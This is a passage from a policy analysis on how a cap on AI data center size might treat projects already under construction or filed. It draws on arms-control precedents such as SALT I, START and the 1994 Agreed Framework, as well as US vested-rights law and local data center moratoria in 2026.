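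Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the *Interim Agreement* (1972) in Moscow on May 26. It was to last five years while the two governments negotiated something better. Both governments promised not to start building additional fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after July 1, but an agreed statement allowed either side to complete launchers "under active construction" on the day of signature.

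The two dates left a five-week gap. A silo begun in that period would have broken no promise about starting, but the statement on completion did not cover it. The delegations had agreed to honor the agreement from the day of signature, before it formally took effect, but the American reply defined this as doing nothing that the agreement would later prohibit. Since the agreement prohibited only starts after July 1, this did not close the gap. The later disputes were about other silos, so the gap seems to have done no harm, but a regulator who set one date for starting a building and another for being allowed to finish it could expect a lawsuit over buildings started between the two.

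In the summer of 1971 the US delegation had proposed an earlier cut-off, the end of that July, for submarines as well as silos. The extra months probably mattered most for submarines, because Soviet leaders did not agree to include them until April 1972, when their shipyards were producing about eight missile submarines a year.

Submarines were also harder to classify because they spend years in the yard. The agreement limited each side to the launch tubes and modern submarines "operational and under construction" on the date of signature, so each side's limit depended on what "under construction" meant. On May 3 the American delegation proposed counting a tube if its submarine was on the building ways, in a launch basin, being fitted out or on sea trials. The Soviets had not accepted this definition when the leaders met three weeks later.

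By that definition, the CIA estimated that the Soviets had 41 to 43 modern boats with 608 to 652 tubes. The Soviets claimed 48 boats, which at 16 tubes each made 768 tubes.

The American counter-offer was 740 tubes, which the chief negotiator, Gerard Smith (1972), called "a relatively safe arbitrary figure" in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*. His team had added 100 tubes on older submarines to the CIA's estimate, which gave a range of 708 to 752. It then worked backwards from the intended ceiling of 950. The Soviets could retire 209 old land-based launchers in exchange for new tubes, so the delegation subtracted 209 from 950 and rounded the result, 741, to 740.

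The two sides argued over these numbers in Moscow on May 25, the day before the signing. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* records Leonid Smirnov, a deputy chairman of the Soviet government, proposing to write 768 into the text. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, replied, "The arithmetic is not hard, the politics is hard." The Americans did not believe the 48 boats existed. If the baseline was too high, the Soviets could build several new submarines before they had to retire anything, and Kissinger said the Senate would never approve that.

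When the talks resumed at half past eleven that night, the Soviets accepted 740, a figure that counted the missile tubes on every nuclear-powered submarine, however old. They would not include about 70 tubes on old diesel boats. Kissinger agreed to leave those out on the condition that any modern missile put on such a boat would count toward the ceiling.

The final ceilings were 950 tubes and 62 modern submarines for the Soviet Union, and 710 and 44 for the United States. Above a baseline of 740 Soviet tubes and 656 American ones, each new tube had to replace an older launcher. By American estimates, the Soviets had between 638 and 682 tubes on nuclear-powered boats, so they could add 58 to 102 more before they had to retire anything. The compromise, which settled a dispute about what was under construction, therefore also allowed the Soviets to build submarines they had not yet begun.

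The two governments had also signed without agreeing when construction starts. The State Department's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting* show American officials working this out in June, after the signing, as they prepared for questions from Congress. The Soviets counted a submarine as under construction once its hull entered the construction hall. Bruce Clarke of the CIA said hull sections for the next boat were lined up outside the hall, waiting to go in. The officials discussed three readings of when the Soviets had to start dismantling old launchers, and Kissinger thought the Moscow record could support more than one. Raymond Garthoff, a member of the delegation, pointed out that one way of counting would delay the first dismantling until 1974.

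Kenneth Rush, the deputy defense secretary, raised a worse problem when he asked what would stop the Soviets from building nine or ten submarines and holding them in the yard until the agreement ran out. Smith said they could build as many as they liked so long as they didn't launch them, but that such a buildup would be clear bad faith and the United States could withdraw.

Both problems would come up with data centers. Some developers now use factory-made modules for power and cooling, so a large part of a building, like the hull sections outside the hall, can be finished before anything stands on its site. A company that expected a cap to be temporary could put up unpowered shells and be ready to fill them when the cap ended.

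### How the missile limits held up

In 1973 American satellites detected new silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile fields. Construction had clearly begun after the cut-off date, so if the silos were for missiles, the Soviets had broken the central promise of SALT I within about a year. The Americans raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, which the two governments had set up for such questions. The Soviets answered that the silos were hardened launch-control centers for the officers who would fire the missiles. Intelligence gathered over the next few years supported this explanation, and the United States dropped the complaint in 1977.

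In another dispute, the Soviets had committed a real but small breach. By early 1976 they were required to dismantle 51 old launchers because of their new submarines, and they had missed the deadline for 41. They admitted it and agreed to finish by June 1. The Americans insisted that no more submarines with replacement tubes begin sea trials until then, and the Soviets kept to both conditions. Similarly, if a developer was late in shutting down an old building, a regulator could refuse to let the new one connect to power until the old one closed.

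The Soviets, too, complained that the large prefabricated shelters American crews put up over Minuteman missile silos during upgrades hid the work from satellites. The United States eventually shrank the shelters. Data centers get a roof early in construction, so the same difficulty would arise at nearly every site. Analysts can use satellite images to count the chillers outside a building but not the racks inside it.

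SALT I stopped the number of launchers from growing beyond what was built or begun, but it did much less to limit what the launchers could do. It allowed modernization as long as silo dimensions did not increase "significantly," which the two sides took to mean by more than 10 to 15 percent. The Soviets then replaced many of their light missiles with the SS-19, which was considerably bigger and carried up to six warheads, where its predecessor had carried one or three. The United States had declared that it would treat any missile much larger than the existing light ones as heavy, but the Soviets had never agreed to that definition, so the SS-19 broke no rule. Both countries' warhead totals rose steeply during the agreement. Similarly, the operator of a grandfathered AI campus could finish the building that the rule allows and later fill it with chips twice as fast.

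The agreement was easier to reach than a scrapping deal would have been, but it still met resistance in Congress. Grandfathering had favored whichever country was building fastest, and many senators disliked that this put the United States at a disadvantage. Congress approved the agreement in September 1972 along with a resolution by Senator Henry Jackson urging the president not to accept inferior numbers in any later treaty. If governments applied the same rule to AI campuses, it would favor the United States, and other countries' legislatures would complain.

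### When an unfinished launcher starts to count

SALT II, which Brezhnev and President Carter signed in 1979, dealt with Rush's worry directly. It counted a submarine's tubes once the boat had begun sea trials. To keep a government from accumulating boats that had not yet reached sea trials, it also barred either side from having more strategic weapons under construction than a "normal construction schedule" would require. A common understanding defined normal as consistent with each side's past or present practice. The Senate never ratified the treaty, though both governments broadly observed its limits for several years.

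A clause like that could stop a company from pouring thirty foundations to reserve thirty buildings, but it would be hard to apply to an industry with no steady practice to compare against. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counts 60 GW of data centers under construction and reports that the largest US cloud companies have never started so much at once. Judged by recent practice, almost any number of new starts might look normal. A regulator would do better to set a numerical limit, for instance that no developer may have more megawatts under construction than it energized in the past two years.

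The two later treaties limited total numbers and did not ban new silos, so they needed a moment at which a new silo joined the total. START, signed in 1991, counted it once crews had finished digging and pouring the concrete, or twelve months after they began to dig, whichever came first. The second test kept a government from leaving a hole unfinished for years to avoid the count. New START, which was in force from 2011 until February 2026, waited until the silo had its door installed and closed. Both tests used events that a satellite could plausibly catch. A rough translation to data centers would look like this:

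| Agreement | When the unfinished weapon counted | Rough equivalent for an AI building |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (silos) | Under active construction at signature | Crews at work on the cut-off date |
| SALT II (submarine tubes) | Start of sea trials | First test run on grid or on-site power |
| START (silos) | Digging and concrete done, or twelve months after digging began | Foundations poured, or a year after excavation began |
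| New START (silos) | Door installed and closed | Roof on and cooling equipment in place |

A drafter who borrows one of these tests should check whether it gives parties a reason to want to be counted early or late. Under START, a silo that counted used up part of a government's allowance, so governments preferred their silos to count late. Under SALT I, submarines already under construction raised the baseline, so the Soviets wanted theirs to count early. Under a facility cap, developers will argue that construction begins with the first bulldozer if the definition decides which buildings are protected, and that nothing has been built until the power is on if it decides how much of an allowance a company has used. A government that needs both rules should write one definition and apply it to both, since a reading that protected more of a company's buildings would then also use up more of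 its allowance.

### York County and the local bans of 2026

American local governments have applied the milder rule to data centers more often than anyone else, usually because state law leaves them little choice. York County, South Carolina, near Charlotte, had difficulty applying the rule from the first meeting. QTS, a large data center developer, was building a campus by Lake Wylie that it planned to extend to nine buildings. Only a few were under construction when the county council held its first vote on a nine-month moratorium. When a councilman asked whether the pause would apply to QTS, the deputy county attorney, Laura Dover, called this "a difficult question to answer with specificity," according to WSOC-TV, a Charlotte television station. A county spokesperson said the next day that the moratorium would cover every project except those with vested rights.

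That settled the principle but left the QTS question open. Neighbors wondered whether buildings that had not yet risen above ground would have vested rights too. Under the classic permit-and-spending rule, most courts would protect the started buildings. South Carolina also has a statute that protects an approved plan for a specific site for two years, so the unstarted buildings might qualify through an approved plan. How vested rights apply to a project built in phases is a separate dispute.

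The York County Council gave final approval to a nine-month data center moratorium on July 13, 2026, by six votes to none. According to *York County Council approves nine month data center moratorium* (Hyslip, 2026), the ordinance bars the county from accepting site plans or issuing land use approvals for new data centers, and it puts pending applications on hold. It contains no general order to stop work, and a moratorium written this way can spare started buildings almost by default. The pause runs into April 2027. In early October the county was still hoping to put out bids for the study that the pause was supposed to allow time for, according to WSOC-TV's *York County hoping to put out bids for data center study* (2026).

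Charlotte made a similar choice in June, when it barred new applications for 150 days. The city's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says residents may see construction continue on projects the city had already approved. WSOC-TV's *Charlotte leaders pass 150-day moratorium on data centers* (2026) reported a warning that stopping projects in the pipeline could expose the city to legal action at taxpayers' expense. Savannah, Georgia, included a vested-rights clause in a moratorium on data centers of 10 MW or more.

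The same fear of lawsuits can also protect projects that have barely begun. A proposal for a 6-million-square-foot data center prompted the council in New Castle County, Delaware, to write new zoning rules. Councilwoman Janet Kilpatrick then introduced an amendment to exempt data centers already in the pipeline, arguing that the county would otherwise face legal challenges. WHYY's *'A modest start'* reported that opponents said the amendment gutted the ordinance. They had a point, since the rules would do little if they exempted the project that prompted them.

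### How much a cap would limit under this rule

The strongest numbers on that complaint come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data center construction and sells its forecasts. Tom's Hardware reported the firm's finding in October 2026 under the headline *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Those projects total 2.3 GW, against 38 GW that the firm expected to come online in 2027. But SemiAnalysis's own post, published the day before, was a forecast that about 2.3 GW, out of about 21 GW in areas with moratoria, was "likely to be delayed." The 21 GW is the better comparison, and the projects likely to be delayed make up 11 percent of it.

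A SemiAnalysis report from September estimated that a nine-month pause would affect 1.5 GW of data center capacity out of roughly 20 GW. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) explain in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* that most of the rest either had protection already or would not need the blocked approval until after the pause ended. Only the projects that were already protected would also escape a permanent cap, since developers can't wait out a limit with no end date. The finding is therefore good evidence that short local bans do little, but weaker evidence about a lasting cap that spares started buildings.

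The construction pipeline is a better guide to the cap's effect. Barkin and colleagues expect 33.8 GW of new capacity in 2027 in the 20 states adding most, and about three-quarters of it is already under construction. A rule protecting physical work would therefore exempt roughly 25 GW, minus any capacity the cap would not have affected anyway. They expect 62.2 GW nationwide in 2028, but most of those projects had not started construction by November 2026. A cap that took effect now with this exemption would have little effect on what opens in 2027 but a large effect on 2028. "Limits little for years" is therefore too pessimistic by perhaps a year, at least nationally.

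It is a fairer description of the very largest sites, which are the ones a cap is meant for. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues count 40 campuses with more than 24 GW in an advanced stage of construction, all due in 2027, or about 600 MW each on average. Under a 400 MW cap, those sites would finish a combined 8 GW or more above the limit, about ten times the size of Abilene. This minimum holds however the 24 GW is divided, because any site below 400 MW leaves more capacity above the limit at the others.

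Vantage has broken ground on ten buildings at the Shackelford campus in Texas, which at its planned 1,400 MW would be bigger than any site now running. If officials counted a building as started once ground was broken, the largest AI site in the world could open a year or so after a law banned sites of that size. Someone who wants a cap to stop the next jump in scale should see this as nearly enough reason to reject the rule, while someone who wants to slow the growth of electricity demand over a decade could accept it.

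Permission to finish a building may also be less useful than it seems, because the building needs other permits to operate. Texas stopped issuing environmental permits for data centers, including those for on-site power, on September 21, 2026, and Barkin and colleagues now treat that freeze as the largest single risk to their forecast. A developer with a vested right in a building can still lack an air permit for the turbines that would power it. A cap that exempted started buildings would have to specify whether agencies must keep issuing the other permits those buildings need. Otherwise, projects could be halted despite the exemption.

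A completion deadline is the simplest way to keep the exemption from lasting indefinitely. If any building not energized within 18 months of the cut-off date lost its protection, C would have more than a year to spare. D, which is at least a year from running, would have to hurry, and a company that had poured foundations mainly to secure the exemption would lose it. The deadline would need an exception for delays caused by the government, such as the one in Texas.

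## The case for protecting projects that have filed for permits

If protection begins only when a crew pours foundations, one of two companies that applied on the same day can miss the cut-off date because one county took four months to review the plans and another took fourteen. Supporters of a filing rule would instead use the application date, which the developer controls and a clerk can prove. Nobody would have to inspect the site or argue about whether grading counts as construction. Supporters also think a government should not change the rules for applicants whose plans it is still reviewing, because officials could then block any project by delaying its review.

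On the invented campus this rule stops nothing, not even building E on its empty lot.

### Where an application already fixes the rules

Washington State is the best-known of the minority of states that protect owners from the day they apply. In most states, a judge has to work out when an owner's spending became substantial. In *Hull v. Hunt* (1958), a dispute over a Seattle apartment building, the Washington Supreme Court preferred a fixed date so that courts would not have to "search through the moves and countermoves of parties," such as a city stalling a permit while it hurried a new ordinance through. The legislature put the rule into statute in 1987. A developer who files a valid and fully complete application for a building permit or to subdivide land gets the zoning in force that day.

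In *Erickson & Associates v. McLerran* (1994), the court refused to make Seattle protect projects from an earlier stage of its permit process, warning, "If a vested right is too easily granted, the public interest is subverted." But in *Town of Woodway v. Snohomish County* (2014), it let a developer rely on local rules that a state board had found unlawful, because the developer had filed complete applications for about 3,000 homes shortly before the board ruled. Early vesting entitles an applicant to review under the old rules, but not to approval. The county later rejected the project because it conflicted with the county's code.

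Texas goes further by letting a project's first permit application fix the rules for every later permit the project needs. This rule is in Chapter 245 of the state's Local Government Code, first enacted in another form in 1987 to deal with cities that added requirements while developers were partway through a long series of approvals. Protection starts at filing, even if officials have not yet checked that the application is complete. If building A's developer had filed one plan covering the whole campus, that filing would have protected all five buildings.

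Texas cities complain that this lets very old paperwork determine the rules for new buildings. In *Harper Park Two v. City of Austin* (2011), a state appeals court allowed a hotel to proceed under 1985 rules because a subdivision application for the land dated from that year. It is less clear how the law applies to data centers outside city limits. Texas Policy Research's *The Hood County Data Center Lawsuit* describes a pending appeal that has exposed uncertainty about how vested rights fit with automatic approval deadlines and county powers.

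California kept the late-vesting rule that had defeated Avco, but in 1979 its legislature gave developers a way to contract around it. In a development agreement, a city or county promises that for a set number of years it will apply the rules in force on the day of signing. The developer usually gives something in return, such as roads, parks or cheaper housing. The local government must approve the agreement by ordinance, which voters can challenge in a referendum, and must check every year that the developer is complying. An appeals court upheld one such agreement in *Santa Margarita Area Residents Together v. San Luis Obispo County* (2000), rejecting the neighbors' argument that the county had bargained away its power to regulate. Critics object that a city can get more in private negotiations than it could lawfully demand as a permit condition, and that neighbors don't see the deal until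 it is nearly done.

Like vested rights elsewhere, all three laws restrain only local governments. Chapter 245 does not bind state agencies. California's statute requires the parties to change or suspend any term that conflicts with a later state or federal law. Washington's Supreme Court held in 2016 that developers could not use early vesting to escape stormwater rules that the state had required counties to adopt. Congress would also have less reason than a state legislature to include such protection in a facility cap. These laws typically respond to towns that rewrite their zoning to defeat one unpopular applicant, which is harder to do with a national limit on size.

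### New York's Executive Order 62

New York has come closest to applying a filing rule to data centers statewide. Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on July 14, 2026. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains that the order directs the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) to pause discretionary permits, which it has some freedom to refuse, for building or expanding data centers of 50 MW or more. Applications that the DEC had found complete before the order are exempt. The pause lasts until another agency finishes a statewide environmental study. Hochul expects the study to take up to a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026).

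The order also does not affect local permits. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that a project of any size may escape the pause if it needs only zoning and building approval from its town. This gap may be small in practice, because a large campus would usually need a state permit for backup generators, wetlands or stormwater. But a data center needs many permits, so a rule that protects companies that have "filed" has to specify which filing counts.

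It is also much harder to get an application declared complete than to file one. Under New York's environmental review rules, an application generally isn't complete until the lead agency has either found that the project will have no significant environmental effect or accepted a draft impact statement. For a campus of several hundred megawatts, that can require many months of studies. Trinity Consultants' *New York Pauses NYSDEC Permitting with First Moratorium for Large Data Centers* adds that the department may now require applicants to declare whether a project involves a data center before it will call an application complete, which makes it harder to pass a data center off as an ordinary warehouse.

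This strictness gives up some of the appeal of a filing date, because the date now depends on when officials act. It also gives both sides reason to pressure the agency whose finding determines protection. King (2026) reported in *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* that, the day before Hochul signed the order, more than 30 state legislators and several community groups urged the DEC to hold any permit approvals for a data center in Genesee County until the project had met environmental and cultural review requirements. The developer, Stream, wants to spend $19 billion there.

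The order would freeze a project that has broken ground but still needs a state permit for its generators, while sparing one that has a complete application but has not started construction. Under New York's ordinary law, as in *Town of Orangetown v. Magee*, the company that has broken ground would usually have the stronger claim. Davis Wright Tremaine lists vested rights among the questions the order leaves unsettled.

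The state legislature made the opposite choice in a bill it passed on June 4, which would pause state permits for data centers of 20 MW or more for a year. The bill would exempt projects that had begun construction by the day it took effect, as DLA Piper notes. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reports that on December 2 the bill was still on its way to Hochul and supporters were rallying for her signature.

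The choice of qualifying step matters a great deal in New York because so many projects exist only on paper. Requests to connect large power users to the state's grid grew from six projects with about 1 GW in 2022 to 48 with about 12 GW at the end of 2025, Utility Dive reported. By May 2026 there were 51 projects with 12.67 GW, and only one was under construction, according to Bisnow's *Data Center Moratorium On Gov. Hochul's Desk Puts Dozens Of Projects In Crosshairs*. These figures include some factories. The independent monitor of the state's electricity market reported in NYISO MMU's *2025 State of the Market Report* (2026) that large power users totaling about 0.5 GW had entered service in the past decade, mostly for cryptocurrency mining. The monitor added that the grid operator cannot predict how many of the waiting projects developers will build.

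A rule that required physical work would have protected about one project in the queue. If a request for a grid connection had been enough, the state would have protected about 25 times as much capacity as it had connected in ten years. The completeness test falls between the two, probably much closer to the physical-work rule.

### One paper mill in Maine

Maine's legislature passed a statewide pause before New York did, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24, 2026, over a single project. The bill, LD 307, would have stopped state and local permits for data centers of 20 MW or more until November 1, 2027, while a 13-member council studied where such sites should go.

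Mills said in her letter to legislators, released by the Maine Governor's Office (2026), that a moratorium was appropriate, but she objected that the bill did not exempt a $550 million data center planned for a former paper mill in Jay. The mill had closed in 2023, and earlier attempts to redevelop the site had failed. The new project was under contract, had several permits and was expected to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. Mills wrote that she would have signed the bill if it had included the exemption.

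Lawmakers had considered an exception and rejected it. Route Fifty's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026) reports that they tried to exempt proposed projects in both Jay and Sanford, so the number of proposed exceptions had already grown to two before the bill passed. Representative Melanie Sachs, the bill's sponsor, called the veto "simply wrong." Seth Berry, who runs the advocacy group Our Power, told News From The States that the concern about Jay was "a pretext and a poor excuse."

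If Mills meant what she wrote, the bill's supporters lost more than they gained by refusing the exemption. At Abilene's prices, $550 million would pay for about 45 MW of buildings without chips. To block that much construction, they gave up an 18-month pause on every large data center in the state. They could reply that exempting Jay would have led other towns to ask for exemptions, and the attempt to add Sanford is some evidence for that.

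A general clause protecting projects with permits by a certain date would probably have covered Jay without naming it. Legislators may find such a clause easier to defend than a favor to one developer, and it gives other towns less to bargain over, but its reach is harder to predict. Mills defended Jay more for its jobs, local support and reuse of an abandoned site than for its early filing, and a project with those three advantages would have had her sympathy whenever it filed. Drafters should expect governors and members of Congress to fight for particular sites whatever the general rule, and should know before bargaining starts how many megawatts each exception would add.

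### Cheap filings and projects nobody builds

The usual objection to the filing rule is that an application costs little, so the rule protects projects that may never be built. The numbers are most extreme in Texas, where more than 1,800 projects were seeking grid connections in August 2026 and the requests under evaluation totaled more than 474 GW (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). That is more than 20 times the combined power of the 99 sites on Epoch AI's list. Developers cannot build most of it, and many file in several places to see which utility answers first.

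A lawsuit in Hill County, Texas, suggests how little a developer might spend before claiming protection. In May 2026 the county voted three to two for a moratorium on new data center construction, and a developer sued for $100 million. According to its *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026), the developer had spent 16 months and nearly $1 million on contractual rights to buy more than 800 acres, at roughly $100,000 an acre, and on the work of securing legal permission for a 1,235 MW data center. At Abilene's prices, a site of that size would cost tens of billions of dollars. The Texas Tribune reported that the county rescinded its moratorium in early June, after the developer sued, so no court ruled on whether so small a stake deserved protection.

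This objection is only partly relevant to a facility cap, because a protected project that nobody builds adds no computing power. Cheap filings do harm in other ways. The owner of a protected application has a right to build above the cap, which becomes valuable once nobody else can get one. The owner can wait, or sell the project to a company that had not planned to build there. Some campuses that would never have attracted money without a cap would get built because of it. And since filing is quick, any gap between the announcement and the cut-off date encourages a surge of applications.

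Governments can make a filing harder to get and harder to keep. New York's completeness test does the first. Texas began something similar after Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit on August 3 of every data center seeking a grid connection. The grid operator will ask developers of projects of 75 MW and above for documents proving they met its entry criteria, according to the newsletter Interconnection.fyi, and it will not let data centers energize in the meantime. Texas law protects applicants from the state's cities and counties, but the state gave them no such protection in its own queue.

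Expiry dates may work better. The *Hull* court relied on them in 1958, arguing that detailed plans cost enough to discourage idle applications and that a permit lapses if work does not start in time. California now lets housing developers lock in the rules with a short preliminary application, but they must file the full application within 180 days and begin construction within two and a half years of final approval. Texas's deadlines are much looser. A city must wait at least five years from the first application before it can treat a project as dormant, and the developer can prevent that by spending 5 percent of the land's appraised value on roads, pipes and similar work. If the Hill County land were appraised at its purchase price, a little over $4 million would be enough.

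The effect of the filing rule depends largely on the length of its deadline. If E had the same 18-month deadline as a building already under construction, it would probably miss it, and the campus would end at 800 MW, the same result as under a physical-work test. A three-year deadline would allow E to go ahead.

Deposits can discourage speculative claims that a deadline would be slow to remove. Hochul's order asks regulators to consider upfront payments by data centers and an insurance pool to protect against speculative projects, according to DLA Piper and the governor's press release, which Orleans Hub reprinted as *NY puts one-year moratorium on large-scale data centers* (2026). The deposit must be large enough to matter. A 2025 Texas law charges large power users at least $100,000 for a first grid study, which is trivial for a company planning a $7.6 billion building. If E's developer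 instead had to deposit 5 percent of the cost without chips, or $120 million, and got it back when the building was energized, the deposit would cost the developer about $10 million a year at 8 percent interest, while a speculator who never built would lose the whole sum.

These measures would greatly shorten the list of protected projects, but they would mostly remove the ones that were never going to open. The companies that can complete an application, pay $120 million and finish within three years are the ones building the largest campuses, which are the target of a size cap. The filing rule therefore suits a short pause meant to protect electricity customers better than a lasting limit on size, because phantom projects are a large part of the problem for those customers. Under a cap, a government that felt it owed something to developers in its queue could refund E's application costs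 or move E to the front of the line for a smaller project under the limit, rather than let it build the larger one.

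## The case for freezing construction first and settling terms later

Supporters of a freeze would stop work everywhere as soon as a government announced that it wanted a cap, and would argue about the unfinished buildings afterwards. This interim promise is called a standstill. A government may know very little about the sites on the day a cap begins, and lasting terms take time to agree. The SALT I talks ran for two and a half years, and Soviet shipyards kept building missile submarines throughout.

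On the invented campus, a standstill on all work would leave 300 MW running, as would the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. A careful drafter would therefore let crews finish B, which would bring the campus to the 400 MW cap. Work on C, D and E would pause, and their owner would not know whether to keep paying contractors or sell the site.

The pause would also give officials time for the inspections and definitions that might have prevented the dispute over the Mutsu.

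### How towns hold off building while they rewrite the rules

A new zoning code takes months of studies, hearings and votes, and developers who learn of it can apply under the old code in the meantime. Towns usually respond with an interim moratorium, which stops them from accepting or approving applications while planners write lasting rules. Many states limit how long a moratorium can run. California lets a city adopt one without the normal hearings if four-fifths of its council find an immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare. It expires after 45 days unless extended, and can last no more than two years in total.

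Even a moratorium can take weeks to pass. The council in Jackson, Mississippi, planned to vote on one in May, but the city attorney advised that it would be legal only after public hearings. The Mississippi Free Press reported that the city promised to delay zoning changes and permits for data centers in the meantime.

The pending-ordinance doctrine gives that sort of promise a legal basis. *Pending Ordinance Doctrine*, a Florida Senate staff report, defines it as a rule that lets a local government deny or hold any application made on or after the day it publicly declares its intent to change its zoning. Floridians often call this "zoning in progress." Washington and Texas have nearly the opposite rule, under which a developer who files before the change keeps the old rules.

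*City of Boynton Beach v. Carroll* (1973) shows how little time a developer may have. In June 1971, Reverend Carroll gave the city preliminary plans for a seven-story apartment complex for the elderly, and the plans basically met its rules. On November 11, the city published notice of a hearing on a 45-foot height limit, or about four stories. Carroll applied for his building permit six days later, the city refused it, and the appeals court sided with the city. His five months of earlier planning did not help him because only the permit application counted.

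The leading case is the Florida District Court of Appeal's *Smith v. City of Clearwater* (1980), in which landowners challenged stricter zoning. The court ruled that a zoning change could count as pending before it reached the city's elected commission, but only if the responsible officials were actively working on it and had documents to show for the work. In *Smith v. City of Clearwater* (1981), the Supreme Court of Florida found no conflict with other rulings.

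A government planning a facility cap could publish a draft and refuse permits from that day, much like Hughes's choice of the day before his speech. Under the Florida version, E would be exempt if its developer had applied before the notice, so pausing it would require an interim moratorium. D already has its permit. The Florida Attorney General wrote in a 2002 opinion that a city may generally revoke an issued permit after a zoning change unless the owner's reliance on it would make that unfair, and D's poured foundations are a good example of that reliance.

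The effect of a pending ordinance varies by state. In Pennsylvania, according to the law firm MacElree Harvey, a town can refuse a building permit because of a pending ordinance, but state law protects a subdivision or land development plan that the developer has already filed. A developer who hears of a coming change therefore files the plan first.

Courts also examine the motive behind a delay. In April 1969, the city commission of Hollywood, Florida, voted four to one to rezone land for a large development. That December, opponents of the project unseated two commissioners who had voted for it. At their second meeting, the new commissioners helped pass a motion that asked the zoning board to reconsider but gave no reason why the land needed rezoning. Thirteen days later, the owners obtained a permit for their first $5 million building. In *Hollywood Beach Hotel Co. v. City of Hollywood*,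 the Florida Supreme Court ruled for the owners in 1976, reasoning that a city that leaves a decision unresolved is responsible for the harm it should have known the delay would cause.

DC BLOX is making a similar complaint in Nashville, Tennessee. It applied to build a data center near the city's zoo, and the council halted the project with a temporary moratorium and agreed to seize the land. The company sued in federal court, claiming that the city had unlawfully singled it out, according to the Memphis Flyer. A judge dismissed the suit, but the company said it would file an amended complaint.

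Limits on how long a pause can last matter more for a facility cap, because pauses can outlast their first deadline. DeKalb County, Georgia, stopped accepting data center applications in July 2025 so that it could write new rules. In June 2026 the commission extended the pause by another 100 days, and about a week later it unanimously rejected the proposed rules, according to WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026). The extension ran through September 30, bringing the total to at least 14 months. The US Supreme Court has suggested that a temporary ban lasting more than a year might deserve special skepticism.

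### What Memphis and Oregon paused

By August 2026, local governments had passed more than 530 laws banning or restricting data centers, according to a count by the news site Heatmap cited in Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* Two of the more prominent pauses, in Memphis and Oregon, stop officials from granting approvals but do not order crews to leave construction sites.

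Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has its Colossus data centers in Memphis. Council member JB Smiley Jr. proposed a moratorium after learning from social media that the company was already building a fourth data center on land it owned. Wittenberg (2026), in *Memphis weighs data center moratorium in city Musk's xAI calls 'home'*, reported that his ordinance would have paused new approvals and left the existing sites alone. The long moratorium failed on October 20, when the council split 6 to 6. CBS News' *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium* gives its length as one year, while West Kentucky Star's *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review* gives 18 months.

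The council then voted 7 to 5 to halt data center approvals for 135 days, until about the start of March 2027. The reports do not mention any clause on projects already begun. An ordinance that only halts approvals would not stop a building that already has them, so the fourth site, which prompted the debate, may well go ahead. Councilwoman Rhonda Logan said of the city's limited power, "The only thing that we can do is land use," and added that Musk could open his first site because the land was already industrial.

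Oregon used the state's permits instead of zoning. On September 8, Governor Tina Kotek told agencies to pause data center developers' requests for state property, including leases, easements and sales, until July 1, 2027. The pause covered only "unapproved requests" (Porter, 2026, *Gov. Kotek pauses data center projects on state land until 2027*), so a developer who already had a lease kept it. On October 9, Kotek went further and directed the state's environmental department to stop issuing air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centers until July. She also stopped it from processing city and county requests to change their wastewater permits to accommodate data centers (Ehrlich, 2026, *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium*). Kotek wanted time to study an advisory committee's recommendations and to let the legislature act in its 2027 session.

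Her letter, as Ehrlich describes it, covers permits not yet issued, so the pause falls on whichever projects happen to be waiting for one. A half-built data center that already has its air and water permits can presumably continue, while one just as far along that still needs a permit for its generators may have to stop, or finish without the generators. On the invented campus, C might be held up while D proceeded if D's developer had gotten its permits sooner.

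A freeze meant to keep a data center campus at its current stage of construction would have to specify which work must stop. Nuclear negotiators have written two such freezes for partly built reactors.

### Three reactors in North Korea

In 1994 North Korea had one reactor operating at Yongbyon, its main nuclear center. It had an electrical capacity of 5 MW and could make roughly one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. North Korea was also building a 50 MW reactor at Yongbyon, a 200 MW reactor at Taechon, and a plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. American officials expected the two unfinished reactors to produce enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. Most of the danger therefore came from unfinished facilities, as it would with AI data centers under a cap set near the size of today's campuses.

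The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on October 21, 1994, after what the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* describes as an 18-month crisis. North Korea promised to stop operating the small reactor, stop building the other two and eventually dismantle all three. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would monitor the freeze.

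In return, an international consortium would build two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material, with a combined capacity of about 2,000 MW and a target date of 2003. According to the research group NTI, North Korea would also receive 150,000 tons of heavy fuel oil by October 1995, 500,000 tons a year after that until the first new reactor was finished, and formal assurances that the United States would not threaten or use nuclear weapons. The *Agreed Framework Between the United States of America* presents the oil as replacing "the energy foregone due to the freeze." Nearly all of that energy would have come from unfinished reactors, so the United States was paying North Korea for the delay in building them.

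The freeze held at the listed sites for eight years. IAEA inspectors lived at Yongbyon, and their cameras and seals covered the small reactor, the extraction plant and about 8,000 spent fuel rods in storage. The oil shipments promised in return often arrived late, and the consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), did not pour the first concrete for a reactor until August 2002.

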